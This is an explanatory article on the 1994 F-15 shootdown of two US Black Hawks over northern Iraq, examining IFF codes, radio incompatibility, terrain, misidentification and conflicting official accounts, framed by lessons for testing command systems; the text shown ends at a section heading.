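# The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq and what it implies for testing AI-enabled command systems

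## What happened over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994?

On the morning of 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Fifteen of the dead were American, and the rest were British, French, Turkish and Kurdish. A mistaken attack like this on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, or fratricide. The weather was clear, and all four aircraft belonged to the same operation. A US Air Force AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a large radar aircraft whose crew tracks, identifies and directs other aircraft, was also in the air. The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area. The fighter pilots did not, and they mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew.

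An Air Force accident board heard 137 witnesses and reported six weeks later. Members of the US Congress then asked its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check the board's work. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) is the most dependable single account because it reprints the board president's opinion and identifies three errors or omissions in the board's work. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), by the engineer Nancy Leveson with Allen and Storey, concluded that all the physical components had worked as intended, except perhaps the electronic identification equipment. If so, checking each machine separately would have given little warning, which is a problem for anyone testing a command network, with or without AI. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, has a fuller version of the analysis and includes the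 board's minute-by-minute timeline.

### The operation and its chain of command

In April 1991, after a failed revolt in Iraq, the United Nations Security Council demanded that the Iraqi government stop repressing the Kurds in the north of the country. The United States and 12 other countries began a relief effort there called Operation Provide Comfort. To protect it, American, British, French and Turkish aircraft enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Official papers call this zone the TAOR ("tactical area of responsibility"). Within it, the coalition set up a smaller security zone for the Kurds, which Iraqi forces could not enter. By the spring of 1994 the operation had run for more than 1,000 days, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later said it had flown over 50,000 hours without a major accident.

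A Combined Task Force with American and Turkish co-commanders ran the operation from Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. The task force included the Combined Forces Air Component, which ran air operations from Incirlik, and the Military Coordination Center, an Army organisation with its forward headquarters at Zakhu, a small town just inside Iraq. About twenty people at Zakhu monitored the security zone and kept in touch with Kurdish leaders, relief agencies and the Iraqi military. Eagle Flight, the Black Hawk detachment that served the center, was based at Diyarbakir in Turkey and flew people and supplies to Zakhu on most days. From there the helicopters often went on to Kurdish villages deeper in the zone, partly to show people on the ground an American presence.

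Authority over the Army's Black Hawk helicopters was split. The Military Coordination Center had "operational control" of them, which is the power to assign tasks and give orders. The air component had operational control of the Air Force's aircraft, but only "tactical control" of the Black Hawks, which is the detailed local direction of their movements.

The fighters' line of command was clearer, at least on paper. The air component's commander worked through a director of operations, who directed each day's flying through a mission director on the ground at Incirlik and an officer aboard the AWACS. The officer aboard the AWACS, a major or lieutenant colonel, was the airborne command element, call sign "Duke". The official accounts conflict on his powers, among other points. The accident board repeated a former air component commander's testimony that the Duke had no decision-making authority.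 GAO found that statement inaccurate because the operation's own rules allowed him to stop fighters from engaging hostile or unknown aircraft. About a week before the shootdown, an officer in that post had called F-15 pilots off an Iraqi aircraft, and his superiors had backed him.

### The crews

Captain Eric Wickson led the pair of F-15s. His wingman was Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, who also commanded the squadron. The lead pilot is completely in charge of a two-aircraft formation, so Wickson had authority over his own squadron commander during the flight. The pair were to enter the no-fly zone first and "sanitize" it, which meant searching it for hostile aircraft by radar and electronic means. The rest of the day's aircraft, which could include 30 to 40 fighters, would follow once they had finished.

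No other aircraft was supposed to enter before that sweep. But the helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, according to Leveson and colleagues, and nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

The AWACS, a modified Boeing 707, flew its orbit in Turkish airspace slightly north of the zone. A mission crew of about nineteen worked at its consoles under a mission crew commander. It was this crew's first day in the operation, so instructors who knew the local routine flew with them. The positions that come into the story are these:

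- The senior director, Captain Jim Wang, supervised the controllers. He sat between the mission crew commander and the airborne command element.
- The en route controller, First Lieutenant Joseph Halcli, was responsible for coalition aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone.
- The no-fly-zone controller, Second Lieutenant Ricky Wilson, was responsible for coalition aircraft inside it.
- The air surveillance officer supervised the technicians who identified and monitored aircraft from outside the operation.

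### Orders and electronic identification

The Airspace Control Order set the standing rules for all aircrews in the operation. To keep aircraft apart, it required fighters to stay more than 10,000 feet above the ground and helicopters to stay below 400. It also required crews to report any unusual occurrence as soon as possible to the airborne command element, or to the AWACS crew if the command element was unavailable. The order listed six such occurrences, including the intercept of an unidentified aircraft.

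The Air Tasking Order was the daily schedule of flights, with times and identification codes. For the Black Hawks, it gave only the words "as required" in place of times, because their plans were uncertain. In the board president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, other aircrews normally learned the helicopters' routes and times only if the helicopter crews radioed them to the AWACS and the AWACS crew passed them on.

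The rules of engagement, which set out when and how weapons may be fired, were deliberately cautious in this operation and meant to slow down any confrontation. If electronic means did not identify an aircraft, a fighter pilot had to make a visual identification pass, flying close enough to recognise it by eye.

The electronic means was IFF, "identification friend or foe". One aircraft sends a radio query, and a transponder on the other answers with a code. If the code is valid, a friendly symbol appears on the first pilot's display. Queries are sent in separate modes, including Mode I, a general signal with 32 codes, and Mode II, which identifies a particular aircraft and has 4,096 codes. Mode IV is encrypted and gives the most confidence, but both aircraft must carry compatible codes for the day. The operation used two Mode I codes that morning, 42 outside the no-fly zone and 52 inside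 it.

Accounts differ even on which modes the written rule specified. *Engineering a Safer World* says the Airspace Control Order made Modes I and IV the primary means of identification in the zone. GAO gives Modes II and IV, and adds that Wickson told his wingman before the flight that they would use I and IV. The difference matters because the Black Hawks were transmitting the correct Mode II codes and the wrong Mode I code.

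### The first hour

The board's timeline is in Greenwich time; local time was three hours later. The AWACS reported on station at 08:45. At 09:21 the two Black Hawks reached the edge of the no-fly zone and called the AWACS on the en route radio frequency. The en route controller answered and labelled their track "EE01", for Eagle Flight. The crew had already set the senior director's screen to show an H, for helicopter, whenever the AWACS detected the flight's Mode I code. At 09:24 the Black Hawks landed at Zakhu and their signals faded.

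The helicopter crews had kept Mode I code 42 and stayed on the en route frequency, although aircraft inside the zone were supposed to change both. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code in the zone and nobody had ever told them it was wrong.

The F-15s took off from Incirlik at 09:35. At 09:54 the Black Hawk pilots radioed the AWACS crew that they were leaving Zakhu for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, and the en route controller restarted their track. The F-15 pilots checked in with the AWACS at 10:05.

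At 10:11 the Black Hawks flew into mountainous country and the AWACS lost their radar and IFF signals. The H disappeared from the senior director's screen. The computer kept moving the track symbol at the last known speed and direction, so the position it showed was an estimate. Two minutes later the air surveillance officer placed a large arrow on the senior director's screen, with a blinking light on his console, to draw his attention to the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not acknowledge it, and after sixty seconds the arrow and the light went off automatically. The air surveillance officer then adjusted the radar to pick up slow-moving objects.

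Wickson called the airborne command element at 10:15, shortly before entering the zone. The reply was "negative words", meaning nothing relevant had changed since the briefing.

### The last ten minutes

The table follows the board's timeline, with details from GAO and from Leveson's two accounts. The right-hand column lists the information available to the AWACS crew, but the board president found no evidence that the mission crew commander, the senior director or either controller was aware of it or responded to it.

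| Local time | Events | What the F-15 pilots had to go on | What the AWACS crew had available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The F-15s enter the zone, now on its radio frequency and Mode I code 52, and report to the no-fly-zone controller. | No word of friendly aircraft ahead | The EE01 symbol, moving on the computer's estimate |
| 10:21 | The AWACS crew removes the EE01 symbol. | Nothing new | No symbol for the helicopters |
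| 10:22 | Wickson reports a radar contact 40 nautical miles away. The no-fly-zone controller answers "Clean there". | A low, slow aircraft with no Mode I reply | No radar contact at that place |
| 10:23–10:24 | The F-15s close in. | A contact that the AWACS has not confirmed | Intermittent IFF replies near the reported contact, then the H again on the senior director's screen |
| 10:25 | Wickson reports the contact again, at about 20 nautical miles. The no-fly-zone controller answers "Hits there". | Confirmation that something is there, but not what it is | More frequent IFF replies from the helicopters |
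| 10:26–10:27 | The en route controller marks the returns "unknown, pending, unevaluated" and tries an IFF check. | No lasting reply in Mode I or Mode IV | Continuous IFF replies, with broken radar returns |
| 10:28 | Wickson sees a helicopter at 5 nautical miles, flies past and calls "Tally two Hinds". May flies past and calls "Tally two". | Two helicopters, which Wickson takes for Iraqi Hinds | Returns from fighters and helicopters too close together to separate |
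| 10:29 | Wickson tells May to "arm hot" and tells the AWACS that he is "engaged". | Wickson's identification | Wickson's call that he is engaging two Hinds |
| 10:30 | Both F-15 pilots fire. | A last Mode I query, with no reply | No new information |

There is no column for the helicopter crews because it would be almost empty. They were on a different frequency and could not hear the fighter pilots talking to the AWACS. From 10:23 until the fighters arrived overhead, the helicopters' transponders sent the AWACS the replies expected of friendly aircraft, at first intermittently and then continuously.

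The evidence is better for the AWACS than for the cockpits because the AWACS carried magnetic tape that investigators could replay. Leveson and colleagues report that Wickson forgot to turn on his cockpit recorder and did not make the radio call that would have reminded May to start his. Some of the account of what the pilots saw and did therefore depends on what they said later, including an account May recorded in the cockpit about 45 minutes after the shooting. Most of the disagreements concern the last minutes before the shooting.

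On the day of the shootdown, Wickson stated that his first IFF query had brought no reply in Mode I but a positive one in Mode IV. Nine days later, he told the board that the friendly reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system anomaly. The board president counted one momentary friendly reply and two failures for Wickson in Mode IV, and one failure for May. Nobody has established why the replies did not come through.

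Sources disagree about who answered Wickson's second call with "Hits there". Leveson and colleagues attribute the reply to the en route controller, as does the running text of *Engineering a Safer World*. But the board's timeline, which the book reproduces two pages earlier, gives the speaker as the no-fly-zone controller. GAO likewise refers to a discussion of the intercept between the F-15 pilots and the no-fly-zone controller. The board's version is very probably correct, since the fighters were by then on the zone's frequency and had reported to that controller on arrival. The mix-up may have arisen because the en route controller marked the returns as unknown two minutes later.

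Each pilot made a single pass. Wickson told GAO that he saw the helicopters for three to four seconds; May, who was further away, said he saw them for two to three. In Leveson's accounts, Wickson also checked the silhouettes against a book of aircraft pictures before he identified them as Hinds. He asked May to confirm the identification and took May's reply, "Tally two", as confirmation. May said afterwards that he meant only that he had seen two helicopters.

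The order of the calls is also in dispute. In the board's timeline, May's "Tally two" comes first and Wickson's "engaged" a minute later. The officer who investigated the charges against May thought it more likely that Wickson had announced the engagement before May answered, as May had said on three occasions. If so, the officer reasoned, Wickson had already relieved his wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters for himself. Much of the later argument over blame depends on which version one accepts.

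The Airspace Control Order required the pilots to report the intercept to the airborne command element, but neither did. The officer in that role knew of it anyway because he could hear the radio. He testified that when he heard the visual identification call, he began to form a plan, mindful that this could be an Iraqi trap, and that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. He had expected them at least to state their intentions or ask for guidance.

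At 10:30, eight minutes after his first radar contact, Wickson fired one missile and destroyed the trailing Black Hawk. On Wickson's instruction, May fired one at the leading helicopter and destroyed it too.

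## Did any equipment fail?

The weapons worked. An F-15 radar picked up low, slow aircraft at 40 nautical miles, and each fighter needed only one missile. The doubts are about the electronic identification, the radios and the radar on the AWACS, which should have stopped the pilots from firing.

The claim that nothing broke comes from Leveson, who repeats in *Engineering a Safer World* the 2002 paper's judgement that every physical component worked exactly as intended, "except perhaps for the IFF system". The IFF is the serious exception, but even without it the claim is slightly too strong if read literally. One radar console on the AWACS was not working that morning, and the en route controller had to move to one of the spare seats the aircraft carries for that reason.

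In a component failure, a part does not do what its specification requires. For example, a transponder might receive a valid query but not reply. In an interaction failure, each part meets its specification, but the parts together produce a harmful result. This happened over northern Iraq, where two working radios could not receive each other.

### What an IFF reply can show

IFF can only identify friends. A fighter's interrogator, the unit that sends the query, gets no reply from an enemy aircraft, but it also gets none from a friendly one if the transponder has failed or a mountain blocks the reply. This is why the rules of engagement included a visual identification pass.

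The modes differ in how much a valid reply shows:

| Mode | What a valid reply shows | Codes | What the Black Hawks were sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General identification; that day, every aircraft in the no-fly zone should have used the same code | 32 | 42, the code for outside the zone, where the rule called for 52 |
| II | Which individual aircraft it is | 4,096 | The correct codes from the Air Tasking Order |
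| III | Identity of a military or civilian aircraft, without encryption | Not relevant here | Not in use in the zone |
| IV | A friendly aircraft, with high confidence | A secret code that changed daily | Never established |

(A set of 32 codes can include a 52 because the first digit runs from 0 to 7 and the second only from 0 to 3.)

Each aircraft's cryptographic equipment must contain the day's Mode IV code before take-off, and the Mode I setting does not affect this.

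### Where the wrong code came from

About two years before the shootdown, someone on the air component's staff changed the instructions for Mode I. Each aircraft had used a single code wherever it flew, but crews now had to switch to a different one inside the no-fly zone. According to Scott Snook, who wrote a book-length study of the shootdown and is *Engineering a Safer World*'s source here, nobody could later recall exactly how or why the change was made.

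The staff announced the new rule through the Air Tasking Order. The planning office at Incirlik printed the order, and messengers carried it to the units on the base. The Army helicopter unit at Diyarbakir received its copy electronically, through an Air Force communications centre. The two versions were identical except that, for at least two years, the special instructions in the helicopter unit's copy did not mention a second Mode I code.

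The Black Hawk crews set code 42 because their orders gave them no other. The AWACS controllers could have corrected them, since they acknowledged afterwards that the Army helicopters had gone months without ever using the correct code in the zone. The AWACS crew had even set up the senior director's screen so that the H depended on code 42, and it would presumably have vanished if the helicopters had followed the rule and changed to 52.

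The transponders sent the code that the crews had set, which was the code in their orders. If anything failed, it was the distribution of the order, which delivered a different text from the one the planners wrote. One could fairly call that a component failure, though no technician would have found it in an aircraft. Leveson treats it as a case of "asynchronous evolution", her term for one part of a system changing while the parts that depend on it do not.

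### Did the wrong code block the reply?

The board president thought so. His opinion, which appears in full in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* (the running title of the same 1997 report), states that the helicopters' transponders had the outside code and that "the result was that the F-15s did not receive a Mode I response". This explanation is natural because the two codes did not match.

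An Air Force task force that later reviewed the identification equipment found a flaw in it. At some settings, an F-15's interrogator should display any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. On 23 April Wickson described four attempts to interrogate the helicopters, including two identical ones at such a setting. The board's report cited three of the four but left out one of the identical pair, which he made when he was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving friendly replies from them more and more often. On both of these attempts, his display should have shown the helicopters' correct Mode II codes, and also their Mode I code even though it was wrong.

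GAO accepted this analysis and called the board president's conclusion erroneous. The board president explained that the report included only the interrogation attempts the board was certain of. He added that Wickson's statement on the day of the shootdown differed so much from his later testimony that it was hard to say how often Wickson had interrogated the helicopters.

That answer points to a weakness in GAO's own argument, which depends on the pilots having remembered their settings correctly. Wickson's cockpit recorder was off, so it cannot confirm his memory. If he was looking only for code 52, the wrong code explains the missing Mode I reply without an equipment failure. If he remembered correctly, his display showed nothing while the AWACS was receiving replies from the same helicopters, and the wrong code cannot be the reason. The Air Force analysis used the pilots' evidence to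 rule out one explanation, but it was inconclusive about what had happened.

The 2002 paper by Leveson and colleagues muddles this point. According to the paper, the board blamed the wrong code for the lack of a Mode IV response, and the task force replied that a Mode IV response should have appeared regardless. In GAO's account, the dispute is about Mode I, and the task force's finding covers only Modes I and II. Leveson's later book describes the dispute correctly.

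### What the tests found

The board first questioned the two pilots and those who had flown the same F-15s on the flights immediately before and after. All of them said the IFF had given no trouble and that they had successfully interrogated other aircraft in Modes I and IV.

A few days after the shootdown, technicians tested both interrogators on the aircraft. They found nothing that would have prevented Wickson's from querying and displaying Modes I, II and IV. May's could query in all three modes and display replies in Modes I and II, but it could not display the test set's Mode IV signals.

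The failed test of May's interrogator was the investigation's strongest evidence of an equipment fault, but later examination did not confirm it. The board had the interrogators removed and sent to two Air Force laboratories, which took them apart without recalibrating them first. The laboratories reported no problem that would have affected performance. GAO reports both results without reconciling them. The fault may have been intermittent, or it may have been in the test set or the connections. Either way, it could explain little, because May tried Mode IV only once and Wickson's interrogator had passed.

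The missile, the crash or the fire destroyed one helicopter's transponder and part of the other's. A Defense Department laboratory examined what was left of the second and concluded that it had been switched on, but could not determine whether it had been fully operational.

The AWACS tape provides better evidence about the transponders. It recorded friendly Mode I and II replies from the helicopters while the F-15 pilots were reporting none, and the replies continued for two minutes without a break. The transponders had therefore not failed, at least in those two modes. But the tape cannot show that the same signals reached the fighters, which were in a different place, and GAO does not report any Mode IV replies on it.

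### The Mode IV puzzle

Mode IV matters most because it was the high-confidence check and Wickson may have received a friendly reply to it. He first called the reply positive and later put it down to a one-second anomaly. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the friendly symbol showed for the first second of the query, and the display indicated no Mode IV reply for the remaining four or five seconds. Leveson warns that the threat of prosecution probably influenced what the pilots said after the shootdown. Wickson made the earlier statement before he had spent nine days under investigation, though that does not prove it true.

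The board president listed five possible causes for the failed attempts, any of which might have combined with others:

- Both pilots may have selected the wrong interrogation mode. This would be a human error, made twice.
- Both interrogators may have processed the replies incorrectly. This would be a component failure, and apart from the odd result on May's aircraft, the tests gave no support to it.
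- Both helicopters' codes may have been loaded incorrectly. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the board's report supported this, and his superior agreed. The sentence stayed in the opinion, with the objection attached to the report.
- The replies may have been garbled. Two helicopters flying close together and using the same code answer the same query at nearly the same moment, and their signals can overlap.
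- Mountains may have interrupted the line of sight between the fighters and the low-flying helicopters.

Wickson's brief friendly reading helps narrow down the explanations. If it was real, then for that second he had the right mode selected, his interrogator worked, and at least one helicopter was carrying a compatible code. An intermittent reply fits garbling or terrain better than a wrong code, which would have been wrong throughout. But Wickson had locked his radar onto the contact before he began his queries, and radar also needs a clear line of sight, so the mountains would have had to block it at just the wrong moments. Garbling doesn't require that coincidence, but nobody has shown that it happened. Investigators staged re-enactments with the same F-15s and different Black Hawks and still could not explain the result.

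This uncertainty weakens the claim that no component failed. If the cause was garbling or terrain, every piece of the IFF equipment may have met its specification, and the shootdown is an even clearer example of an accident without component failure than Leveson claims. But if an interrogator misread a valid reply, a component did fail, and a correct reading would most likely have saved the helicopters. Neither the board nor GAO could determine which happened, and probably no one will, because one transponder was destroyed and the other was badly damaged.

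### Radios that could not talk to each other

The radios are a much clearer case. The F-15s had HAVE QUICK II radios, which resist jamming by changing frequency many times a second. Another radio can follow the conversation only if it makes the same changes at the same time, which requires compatible equipment and shared cryptographic settings.

According to *Engineering a Safer World*, one of the two Black Hawks had a HAVE QUICK II radio but could not use it. Because some of the Army's helicopters lacked HAVE QUICK II, the air component had refused to give the helicopter unit the cryptographic support it needed to synchronise with everyone else. The other Black Hawk had an older version, HAVE QUICK I, which was incompatible with the fighters' radios. Accounts of the shootdown often say only that the Army helicopters lacked HAVE QUICK II.

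The F-15 radios could avoid this problem by working in an ordinary mode, without the frequency changes. The Airspace Control Order told the pilots to use that mode when certain aircraft without the new radios were in the zone, but its list of those aircraft did not include the Black Hawk.

The helicopters were also still on the en route frequency. The operation's commander testified that this arrangement had been briefed to him as a safety measure because the Black Hawks did not have HAVE QUICK. Nobody changed the F-15s' procedures to match. The source for this testimony is Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed, who attended the public hearings and wrote a book about the case. Leveson notes that the board's report, Snook and GAO all omit it. If the testimony is accurate, the crews were again following instructions, not making a mistake.

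The Black Hawks were listening on a different frequency from the fighters, and the fighters were transmitting in a mode the helicopters could not follow instead of the ordinary one. Either problem alone was enough to stop the pilots from talking to each other. Leveson observes that someone looking for a culprit could therefore dismiss the wrong frequency as irrelevant, but preventing the next accident requires correcting both problems.

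Leveson and colleagues cite testimony, also from Piper's book, that the helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and argued that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. The new radios did not arrive until after the shootdown.

### Mountains

Radar needs a clear line of sight to its target. On the way to Irbil, the Black Hawks deliberately flew low through a valley between steep mountains so that the terrain would hide them from Iraqi air defence radars, but it also hid them from the AWACS. The 400-foot ceiling on helicopters kept them low enough for the mountains to block the radar's view.

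The radar was working properly when it lost the helicopters at 10:11, and the crews were flying properly. They were using the terrain to hide from hostile radars, which also hid them from the radar the AWACS relied on to track friendly aircraft.

The same mountains interfered with radio. The Black Hawks carried satellite radios to get around this, but the crews could use them only after landing. In the air, they had only line-of-sight radio to report their position to the AWACS crew, which could no longer track them.

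The data link that sent the AWACS crew's picture of the airspace to the ground also worked properly. After the crew removed the helicopters' symbol, however, the picture the mission director relied on no longer showed them.

### How far the claim holds

| Item | What its design or instructions required | What it did | What the whole system needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk transponders, Modes I and II | Answer a query with the code the crew had set | Answered; the AWACS recorded the replies | A reply that the fighter pilots would see as friendly |
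| F-15 interrogators, Modes I and II | Display valid replies and, at some settings, any reply | Passed the tests, but by the pilots' account displayed nothing | The replies that the AWACS was receiving, on the fighters' displays |
| Mode IV equipment at both ends | Produce a friendly symbol if the codes were compatible | Gave one brief friendly reading, then none | A steady reading, or a rule that a brief one was reason to hold fire |
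| Helicopter unit's Air Tasking Order | Carry the same instructions as the Incirlik copy | Left out the second Mode I code | One set of codes, known to everyone |
| F-15 radios | Resist jamming, with an ordinary mode available | Worked | A mode that the helicopters could receive |
| Black Hawk radios | Reach the AWACS on the assigned frequency | Worked, within line of sight | Contact with the fighters and the no-fly-zone controller |
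| AWACS radar | Detect aircraft within line of sight | Lost the helicopters behind mountains, then picked up broken returns | Knowledge of where friendly aircraft were when radar could not see them |
| Data link to the ground | Pass on the AWACS crew's picture | Passed it on | A correct picture to pass on |

Leveson's claim holds for the radios, the radar and the data link, which met their specifications. The harm came from how they interacted. The claim is unproven for the IFF, because the tests found one fault that then disappeared, and no one has explained why a friendly reply in the most trusted mode lasted a second at most.

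The changes made afterwards fit this reading. The Black Hawks got new radios, and until that work was complete, the fighters had to use a frequency and mode that the helicopters could receive. According to GAO, every aircraft also needed spoken confirmation of a positive Mode IV check before entering the zone. That check tests the whole exchange, from one aircraft's query to the other's reply, with the day's codes loaded, which a bench test of either unit alone could not do.

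It is harder to say whether the people failed. Judged by the written rules, the Black Hawk crews largely did what was required, at least under the version they had received, but the F-15 pilots did not, because they never reported the intercept to the airborne command element. The Air Force's task force, which drew on more than 120 people, found two breakdowns in individual crew performance. The AWACS crew did not provide an accurate picture of the airspace, and the F-15 pilots misidentified their target. An official familiar with the investigations put the number of separate mistakes at more than 130.

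## Why did neither the pilots nor the AWACS crew recognise the helicopters?

The pilots had a radar contact that did not answer IFF, and the visual identification pass was the safeguard for that situation. The weather was clear and Wickson flew within about 1,000 feet of the helicopters, but he mistook them for Hinds. Nobody aboard the AWACS corrected him, although the en route controller had heard from the Black Hawk pilots half an hour earlier. The pilots learned very little from looking at the helicopters and filled in the rest from what others had told them. The AWACS crew had better information, but they had stopped following the helicopters, and most of them thought helicopters were someone else's job.

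### What the pilots could see

Wickson testified that he flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 300 feet above them. F-15 pilots are not used to flying near the ground, and this was a narrow valley between high mountains. He told GAO that he had worried about ground fire, other aircraft and flying into the ground, so he stayed high for as long as he could and then dropped down briefly. During the pass he was also making a radio call and pulling out his guide to helicopter silhouettes. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes his testimony that he got only "three quick interrupted glances of less than 1.25 seconds each".

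Each Black Hawk carried six American flags, and those on the doors measured two feet by three. At Wickson's distance, a flag that size would look about as wide as a two-millimetre mark at arm's length. Someone with good eyesight could make it out on a parked helicopter, but Wickson was flying at more than 700 feet per second and looking in brief glances. The helicopters' dark green paint also blended into the green valley.

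The accident board tested how much a pilot could see in these conditions by having an F-15 approach a Black Hawk at various heights, distances and angles, and filming the approaches. The test pilots could not identify the Black Hawk or see any of its flags, and the board concluded that Wickson and May probably could not have seen the markings.

The re-creation explains why Wickson did not see that the helicopters were American, but not why he was confident that they were Hinds. If nobody could recognise a Black Hawk from such a pass, nobody could reliably recognise a Hind from it either. At most, he could properly have reported two helicopters of unknown type, which would not have met the rules of engagement's requirement for an identification.

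These Black Hawks looked something like Hinds, which partly explains the pilots' mistake. For the long flight to Irbil, they carried extra fuel in two pontoon-shaped 230-gallon tanks mounted below the side doors. A Hind carries weapons on short wings, and the pilots said they did not recognise the difference between the two shapes.

The pilots' training had not prepared them to recognise the Black Hawks. None of the pictures of Black Hawks they had studied showed the external fuel tanks that these two carried. The Army had supplied the photographs and had taken them from the ground, where soldiers usually see helicopters. None showed the view from above and behind that a fighter pilot usually has. Pilots also practised on "beer shots", blurred pictures that imitate a glimpse at high speed, but few of these showed Army helicopters. The training concentrated on fast, high-altitude aircraft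 because F-15s mainly fight those, and only five per cent of the slides in the last session before the shootdown showed helicopters. The pilots had also missed some training in the previous four months, partly because their wing was moving between bases in Germany.

The colour could have warned the pilots, because Iraq painted its Hinds light brown and desert tan, while the Black Hawks were green. But no briefing or training session had covered Iraqi helicopter camouflage. May's combat experience did not help either. He had the only confirmed kill of an enemy Hind in the Gulf War, but he had fired from beyond visual range and never saw it.

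Even a correct identification of a Hind would not have shown that it was Iraqi, because Syria also flew Hinds, as did Turkey, a coalition member. Wickson told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, but acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian.

### What the pilots expected to see

Scott Snook, who wrote *Friendly Fire*, was an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and had himself been a victim of friendly fire, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press. The table of contents on the bookseller Fishpond's site shows that his chapter on the pilots covers what they actually saw, expected to see and wanted to see. The argument is that a glimpse of a dark helicopter with something sticking out of each side fits more than one type, and a viewer who cannot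 tell which it is but expects a Hind will experience simply seeing a Hind.

The pilots had strong reasons to expect no friendly aircraft. Besides the rule that nobody entered the zone before their sweep, they had received these messages, most of them that morning:

- The flowsheet, a timetable that pilots carry on the knee as their main reference in flight, listed the F-15s as the first mission into the zone and included no helicopters.
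- The briefing before the flight went through the flowsheet and the Air Tasking Order in detail, and nobody mentioned helicopter flights missing from the flowsheet.
- A handwritten sheet of last-minute changes, which the pilots received on the way to their aircraft, had nothing about Black Hawks.
- Just after Wickson started his engines, the mission director told him by radio that there was no new information since the Air Tasking Order. The airborne command element gave him a similar answer before he entered the zone.
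- When fighters reported on station, the AWACS crew usually gave them a "picture" of the aircraft in the area. This time they gave none.
- To Wickson's two reports of a contact, the no-fly-zone controller answered "Clean there" and then "Hits there". If he had identified the contact as friendly, he would have said "Paint there".

The flowsheet, the briefing, the sheet of changes and the two radio answers all depended on a schedule that had never given the helicopters' times. Repeated assurances that nothing had changed made the pilots more confident without giving them any new evidence about who was in the zone.

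Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, traced how this belief could have grown stronger. They used the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea of a schema, a general picture of the world that directs a person's attention, shapes how they interpret what they find, and is in turn shaped by it. In their analysis, the pilots knew that a Black Hawk might fly at some point that day, but everything else suggested that none was there yet. Each later event, including the missing IFF replies and the mistaken visual identification, strengthened the belief until only a clear contradiction could have changed it, and none came.

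Rafferty and colleagues reconstructed all this from accounts written after the shootdown, so they show a plausible process, not what the pilots actually thought. Leveson is wary of complex explanations and offers a simpler one, that the pilots believed what they were told. The two accounts are compatible. Leveson also cites the well-known finding that people are slow to give up a belief when the evidence against it is ambiguous.

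One piece of testimony fits badly with both. The commander of the operations support squadron said he had warned the fighter squadrons every week about misidentifying aircraft. He told them that any helicopter they picked up on radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations, and that a missing electronic reply could have many innocent causes. "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong," he said. If the pilots took in this warning, they had heard both that helicopters in general were probably friendly and that no friendly aircraft were there that morning, and they acted on the second message.

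Snook's third question, about desire, may help to explain why. The pilots had prepared for combat by drawing loaded sidearms and taking off their wedding rings, and Snook argues that the encounter was a rare chance for peacetime pilots to fight. F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown and all the fighter shootdowns over Bosnia. The task force's commander told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots was part of the reason for the F-15 pilots' haste. Leveson answers that nobody can know another person's motives.

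The role of desire is the weakest part of the account because no evidence could settle it. A poor view and a strong expectation are enough to explain the misidentification, but not why the pilots were satisfied with one pass each. The helicopters were so slow that, by the mission director's estimate, the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them inside the zone. May told GAO, "We should have taken another pass," but added that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time. Snook attributes the pilots' haste to defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic. *Lessons from the Red Sea* (Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, 2024) similarly summarises his view as a predisposition to see unknown aircraft as enemies, which led to snap judgements.

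### "Tally two"

May was supposed to check Wickson's identification of the helicopters. Wickson said that he had "tallied two Hinds" and asked May to confirm. May made his own, more distant pass and answered "Tally two".

In an interview with investigators, May said that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. Wickson's call had led him to expect Hinds, and he saw nothing to contradict it. Six months later, at the hearing on the charges against him, he said that he could identify them as Hinds. Nobody can establish which statement is true, but the earlier one describes how the check failed. May took the helicopter type from Wickson, who was relying on him to check it.

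A second observer is useful only if he could reach a different answer. Wickson asked May to confirm two Hinds, so May could give a short reply that was true of any two helicopters. If Wickson had asked "What are they?", May would have had to name a type or admit that he could not.

Wickson's radio call to the AWACS then made the mistaken identification sound better supported than it was. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes the call as "Tiger Two has tallied two Hinds, engaged". Tiger Two was May, the wingman, so anyone who took the call literally would have understood that he had identified the helicopters, though by his own first account he had not.

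Fighter pilots have a strong custom of saying as little as possible on the radio, because every call distracts someone who is already very busy. This custom discouraged Wickson from asking what "Tally two" meant. Snook suggests that the pilots also heard what they expected to hear. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers use standard phrases to guard against this, but May's calls were not standard. According to Piper, flying schools have since used the exchange as an example of "the poorest radio communications possibly ever given by pilots during a combat intercept".

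The accident board thought that May's answer had reasonably led Wickson to believe May had made a second, independent identification. The officer who investigated the charges against May disagreed, partly because Wickson had begun to play down at the hearing how much he had needed the confirmation. The disputed order of the calls matters for blame, but the check failed either way. If "Tally two" came first, it did not answer the question, and if it came second, Wickson had not waited for an answer.

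### How the AWACS crew lost track of the helicopters

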